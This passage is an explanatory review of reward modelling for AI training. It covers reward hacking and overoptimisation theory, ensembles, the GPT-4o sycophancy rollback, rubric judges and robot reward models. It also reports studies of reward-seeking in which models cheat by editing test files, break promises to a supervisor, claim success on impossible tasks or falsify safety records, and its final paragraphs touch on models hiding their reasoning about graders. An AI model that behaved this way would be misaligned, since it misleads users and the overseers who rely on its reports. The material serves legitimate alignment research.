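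Skalse and colleagues proved that if all such random policies are possible, an unhackable proxy must either be constant, and so useless, or rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. For single responses, the proxy can then differ from the true reward only in its zero point and unit. They concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized".

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, as they partly acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, although no one expects training to produce a dishwashing robot that does so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised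 policy does worse by the true reward than the policy it started from. In the best-of-n example, 64 draws would count as reward hacking and 16 would not, although the true reward is already past its peak at 16.

Developers usually have evidence that a reward model's average error is low, but this may not be enough to ensure a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of training data for which the reward model meets that level and the optimised policy is still bad. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

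For example, suppose a starting policy gives a particular response once in a million times. That response has a value of −1 but a score of 2, while every other response has a value and a score of 0. The reward model's average error is then 0.000003, and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would most likely not contain the response. The best policy gives the bad response about 2 per cent of the time if the KL coefficient β is 0.2, but 99.8 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. A KL penalty can therefore work well at one setting and fail almost completely at another, and a low average error does not rule out this failure.

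### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models with heavy-tailed errors, a case in which no setting of the KL penalty guarantees protection. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The bell curve is light-tailed. In one heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by at least 10 at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. With errors above a million, the same increase takes a divergence of about 0.00015.

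Such a policy can score as highly as we like while being no more useful than the one it started from. However, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value increases without limit as the KL penalty is loosened. But they suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice, and Gao and colleagues' falling curves support this.

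They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Using the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, a small gain for a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the researchers tested only two fairly small reward models. Capping the reward would rule out this particular failure.

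### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model whose scores a policy could exploit. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

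With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO, the variant of DPO with a fixed target gap, was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or no decline with the largest model. A length penalty changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

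Rafailov and colleagues explain why this can happen, using the example of a prompt with three possible responses. One rater prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the first two are relative to each other, and here it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third, as long as the first two remain equally likely. The comparisons don't prevent training from moving probability to responses that no rater has seen, and in a small simulated task, all three methods did so.

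These results use GPT-4 as the gold standard, so they also miss mistakes that people and GPT-4 share. They do show that overoptimisation still occurs without a reward model. Removing the reward model also removes a warning sign, because the accuracy of the scores implied by a DPO policy had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

### Limiting the KL divergence

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments it worked like stopping training early. The policy settled at a lower KL divergence with a penalty, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without one. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, stopping at the right point works as well as using a penalty, and either method requires the developer to know how far to optimise.

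In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 25 per cent of the labels reversed, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation on its own also left the policy with a markedly lower gold reward. The penalty discourages every change to the policy, including improvements.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

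Coste and colleagues proposed training several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points, and using the disagreements between them. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the reward models disagree.

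Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a second response 1.5. Averaging favours the first response, 2 to 1.5, and so rewards whatever error raised the fifth model's score. Taking the lowest score favours the second response, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the second, because it reduces the first response's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.5.

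In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, both pessimistic methods avoided overoptimisation even with noisy labels, while averaging avoided it only with clean ones. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance, and the penalty was a twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed.

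These are good results, but the test suited ensembles well. Reversing labels at random causes errors that differ between reward models, the kind an ensemble can detect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because in some cases all the reward models made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when only the later training on comparisons differed.

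*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both findings mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score converges on the best policy for the reward its members have in common. If their errors are independent and cancel out, that is the gold reward. If they share a bias, the policy converges on the biased target, and adding members does not help. Pessimism has the same weakness because it relies on disagreement between members, and a shared mistake produces none. If every reward model has learned from raters who missed the same falsehoods, the members will agree in rewarding them.

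*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* describes a way to build an ensemble of reward models with less computation, using a single network with three output layers that each give their own score. It performed about as well as three separate reward models, but errors that arise in the shared part of the network, which is almost all of it, will probably affect all three scores.

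### Fresh comparisons

The remaining remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's own responses, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of text that optimisation has started to produce. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict that the gold reward should rise by βd ln k if developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and retrain the reward model each time. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so most of the benefit comes early.

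In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains flattened after about three rounds, roughly as the formula suggests. Some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried, though the amount was small.

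Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as expected, because it gives the reward model more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with no more data than it had, so where the comparisons come from matters as well as how many there are. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one, although ensembles did better when the reward models were larger.

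Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original supervised policy was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model. However, restarting discards whatever the policy had learned and limits how far later rounds can optimise it.

On this evidence, fresh comparisons are the most promising of these remedies, because they correct the reward model where the policy is exploiting it. They also require the most human work, and they can correct only mistakes that raters notice. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey of reward hacking that policies and their evaluators often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. The four-round experiment could not test this, because the same gold model labelled every round and was used to judge whether the policy had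 improved.

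## How have reward models fared in deployed systems?

The clearest public case of reward signals going wrong in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

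### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

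OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

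In an invented example of how this can happen, the primary signal scores an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows the combined scores and how often the best policy flatters if training starts with both responses equally likely and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs signal | Honest response | Flattering response | How often the policy flatters |
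|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 82% |

At a weight of 0.3, the combined reward still favours honesty, but the policy flatters a third of the time. The first small step makes little difference, so a developer who tested only that step might well approve it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured it, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers'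 impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between responses shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A policy trained to win users' approval should do well on all three measures, whether or not its advice is sound.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users opt in to early versions. In its first account, it said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. That may help more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

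### What the episode shows about comparisons

The episode is only indirect evidence about reward models fitted to comparisons. A thumbs-up rates a single response and comes from a user who chose to vote and who may be the person being flattered, whereas a paid rater compares two responses under instructions, usually in someone else's conversation. OpenAI does not say what signal had restrained sycophancy, but if it was a reward model fitted to comparisons, the episode partly counts in favour of such models.

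Side-by-side choices were one of the measures in the user trial, and they evidently gave too little warning of the problem. This fits the experiments in which people rated sycophantic advice more highly, and suggests that predicting users' approval more accurately would not have fixed it.

The two accounts also differ slightly on how new the thumbs signal was. The first describes such feedback as a regular part of training, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward based on it. OpenAI may previously have used the feedback in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had used it as a reward, and said it was "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

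OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the signals, the results of the evaluations or measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to test that signal's part in the failure.

### What DeepSeek uses instead

Other developers have reduced the role of the traditional reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that written rubrics, generative reward models and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. It notes that reward models trained on preferences work for many kinds of tasks but can be opaque, while programmed checks are reliable but work only when a computer can verify the outcome.

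DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose programmed checks for reasoning early on. Its 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), says the company avoided a neural reward model because it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. The developers later added a reward for keeping the output's language consistent, which slightly reduced performance but made the text more readable. This reward served a human preference, but the developers decided for themselves what readers would want instead of asking people to compare responses.

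DeepSeek went further with its next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), fixed rules or test cases provide the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the reward model that outputs only a number with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself acts as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together. DeepSeek says this approach requires only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations".

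These rewards train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. The released model then learns to match the specialists' output probabilities on responses it writes itself, so errors in the rewards can reach users only through the specialists.

DeepSeek argues that building the judge into the policy makes the scoring "highly robust", because the judge can draw on all of the policy's reasoning. An obvious risk is that a network that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe may recommend it and then score that recommendation highly. In describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't report how many human annotations it used, who wrote the rubrics, how often the judge agrees with people, or whether the policy learned to exploit the judge.

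Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining faults in these systems come from people's judgements or from a model's failure to learn them. To separate the two, they would need the raters' instructions, the raw judgements and the reward model's scores for the same responses. Neither OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o nor DeepSeek's description of its judge provides these.

Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a programmed check on the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a guess with invented reasoning attached. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that a developer who can verify an answer still has to decide what to reward, since they may also care about style, consistency or length.

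### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer and sorts the criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and pitfalls. A judge, normally a language model, decides which criteria each response meets. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. Its rubrics evolve during training, and its judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1.

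Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, calculated the reward as

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of pitfalls avoided) / sum of all weights.

For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose, 1 for being brief and 3 for not telling the patient to stop treatment. A response that meets every criterion except brevity scores 11/12, or 0.92. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed minimum and maximum.

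Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent of both. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

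| Judge during training | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Both judges made errors such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for a response that was on the right topic but never made the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions.

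Using a strong judge did not fix faults in the rubrics. Strong AI judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original policy when they saw no rubric. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that reward a response for including something, which a policy can often meet by writing more. All of these judges were language models, so the result shows only that their verdicts differed with and without the rubric, and people might agree with either.

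*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic. It argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Both papers may be right, because random errors do less harm than consistent ones like those the judges made in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

### Which assumptions survive

Each replacement removes some assumptions about human judgement and keeps others.

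| Source of the reward | What people provide | What developers no longer assume | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | Tests or correct answers | Any model of how raters choose | Passing the check means doing the task |
| Written rubrics | Criteria and weights | That frequent choices show strong preferences | The writer can foresee what matters, and the judge reads it as intended |
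| AI-labelled comparisons | Principles for the AI judge | That raters are attentive and consistent | The AI's choices reflect what people want, and usually fit the Bradley-Terry model |
| Generative reward models | Verdicts to learn from, often with criteria | That a bare score is enough | The verdicts are right, and the written reasons are the real ones |

With comparisons, a spelling mistake can appear to matter as much as dangerous medical advice if raters reject both equally often. Rubrics handle this problem well because they can deduct 1 point for the spelling mistake and 10 for the dangerous advice. But adding up the points assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses, so an answer with enough minor strengths could still score well despite a serious error.

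Rubrics also bring back part of the difficulty that reward modelling was meant to avoid, because whoever writes one has to think of possible faults in advance. Someone comparing two responses can object to a fault that nobody predicted. A judge that reads ordinary language can apply a criterion more sensibly than a points formula can, but it can't apply a criterion that the rubric leaves out.

When a model writes the rubric, people's judgements have even less direct influence. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for meeting its own criteria could choose a few trivial ones, so the method also scores the answer against a separate reference rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons to train its rubric writer, which is rewarded when its criteria rank the report people preferred above the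 one they rejected. The policy isn't trained against a reward model fitted to comparisons, but any bias in the raters' choices can still reach it through the rubric.

### Reward models for robots

Researchers also train reward models for robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes video as well as text, to score a robot's progress over a whole attempt from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Most existing recordings showed successes, so they created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, they relabelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short.

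Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on a benchmark of 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels. Their 8-billion-parameter model had the smallest average error, at 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. They then used several rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen.

| Reward during training | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
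| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict on each attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The learned reward provided much of the benefit of human verdicts on both tasks. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 75 and 50 per cent is five trials. More accurate reward models also produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. This link is closer than the one found among decent reward models for chatbots, perhaps because the researchers measured errors in the size of the scores as well as their order.

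Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, trained a model to score single attempts and to compare pairs of attempts, and checked both against human ratings on 1,000 test cases. The rank correlation with people, which would be 1 if the orderings were identical, was 0.42 for single scores and 0.55 for pairs, compared with 0.38 and 0.49 for RoboReward. Every model tested did better on pairs, which supports the usual preference for comparisons, but even a correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot of disagreement with people.

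GPT-5 mini supplied the training labels, and its scores contradicted its own comparisons on about 20 per cent of pairs. The researchers kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are the wrong way round, so both become 2.5, which rounds to 3. The researchers proved that, before rounding, such corrections bring the scores closer to the truth if the comparisons are right. If the judge has a consistent bias, the corrected scores will reflect it more closely.

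Wang, Zhan and colleagues also tested their reward model by using it to train a policy that generates videos of a robot carrying out instructions. Human judges preferred these videos to those from a policy trained with RoboReward in about 69 per cent of 68 comparisons. The test involved no physical robot, so Lee and colleagues' small trial is better evidence of practical use.

### Policies that consider what the grader wants

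Even an accurate reward can fail to produce the intended behaviour. This problem, called the reward-result gap, matters more when a policy can reason about how its work will be scored. If a grader rewards exactly what users want, a policy that tries to help users and one that tries to score well will behave identically during training, so no reward can distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell such policies apart. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a programmed check or a monitor. The method changes those beliefs and measures whether the policy's behaviour changes in response.

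They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does.

A copy that follows users will use the style less when the grader rewards it, so the gap will be negative. A positive gap means the grader's preferences have more influence than the users'. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

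The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. They then taught copies from an early and a late stage either that the grader valued completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task.

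| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader valued completion | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents. The striking result is therefore the drop to 9 per cent when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A developer who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the model had learned to keep its promises.

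Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On one coding style, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Automated tests supplied the training reward for both models, so using such tests in place of a reward model does not remove the problem.

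The evidence is limited because the rise in reward-seeking comes from a single run, the tasks were mostly short, and the results varied between tests. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. When the researchers checked their method on a model trained to please users, the method wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader in three of four tests. They suspect that this training had not fully worked.

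*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) cites related evidence from Anthropic's system cards for two other models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where it never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Højmark and colleagues caution that such findings show awareness of a grader but do not directly measure reward-seeking.

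In released products, explicit reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the task seems to be rare. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, found it, after manual review, in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

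Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late o3 checkpoint with the version that OpenAI released after alignment training. In a test where the model can either admit that it failed an impossible coding task or claim to have solved it, reasoning about the grader fell only from 62 to 58 per cent of attempts. In another, which tempts the model to falsify safety records, such reasoning fell from 55 to 3 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95 to 1 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference.
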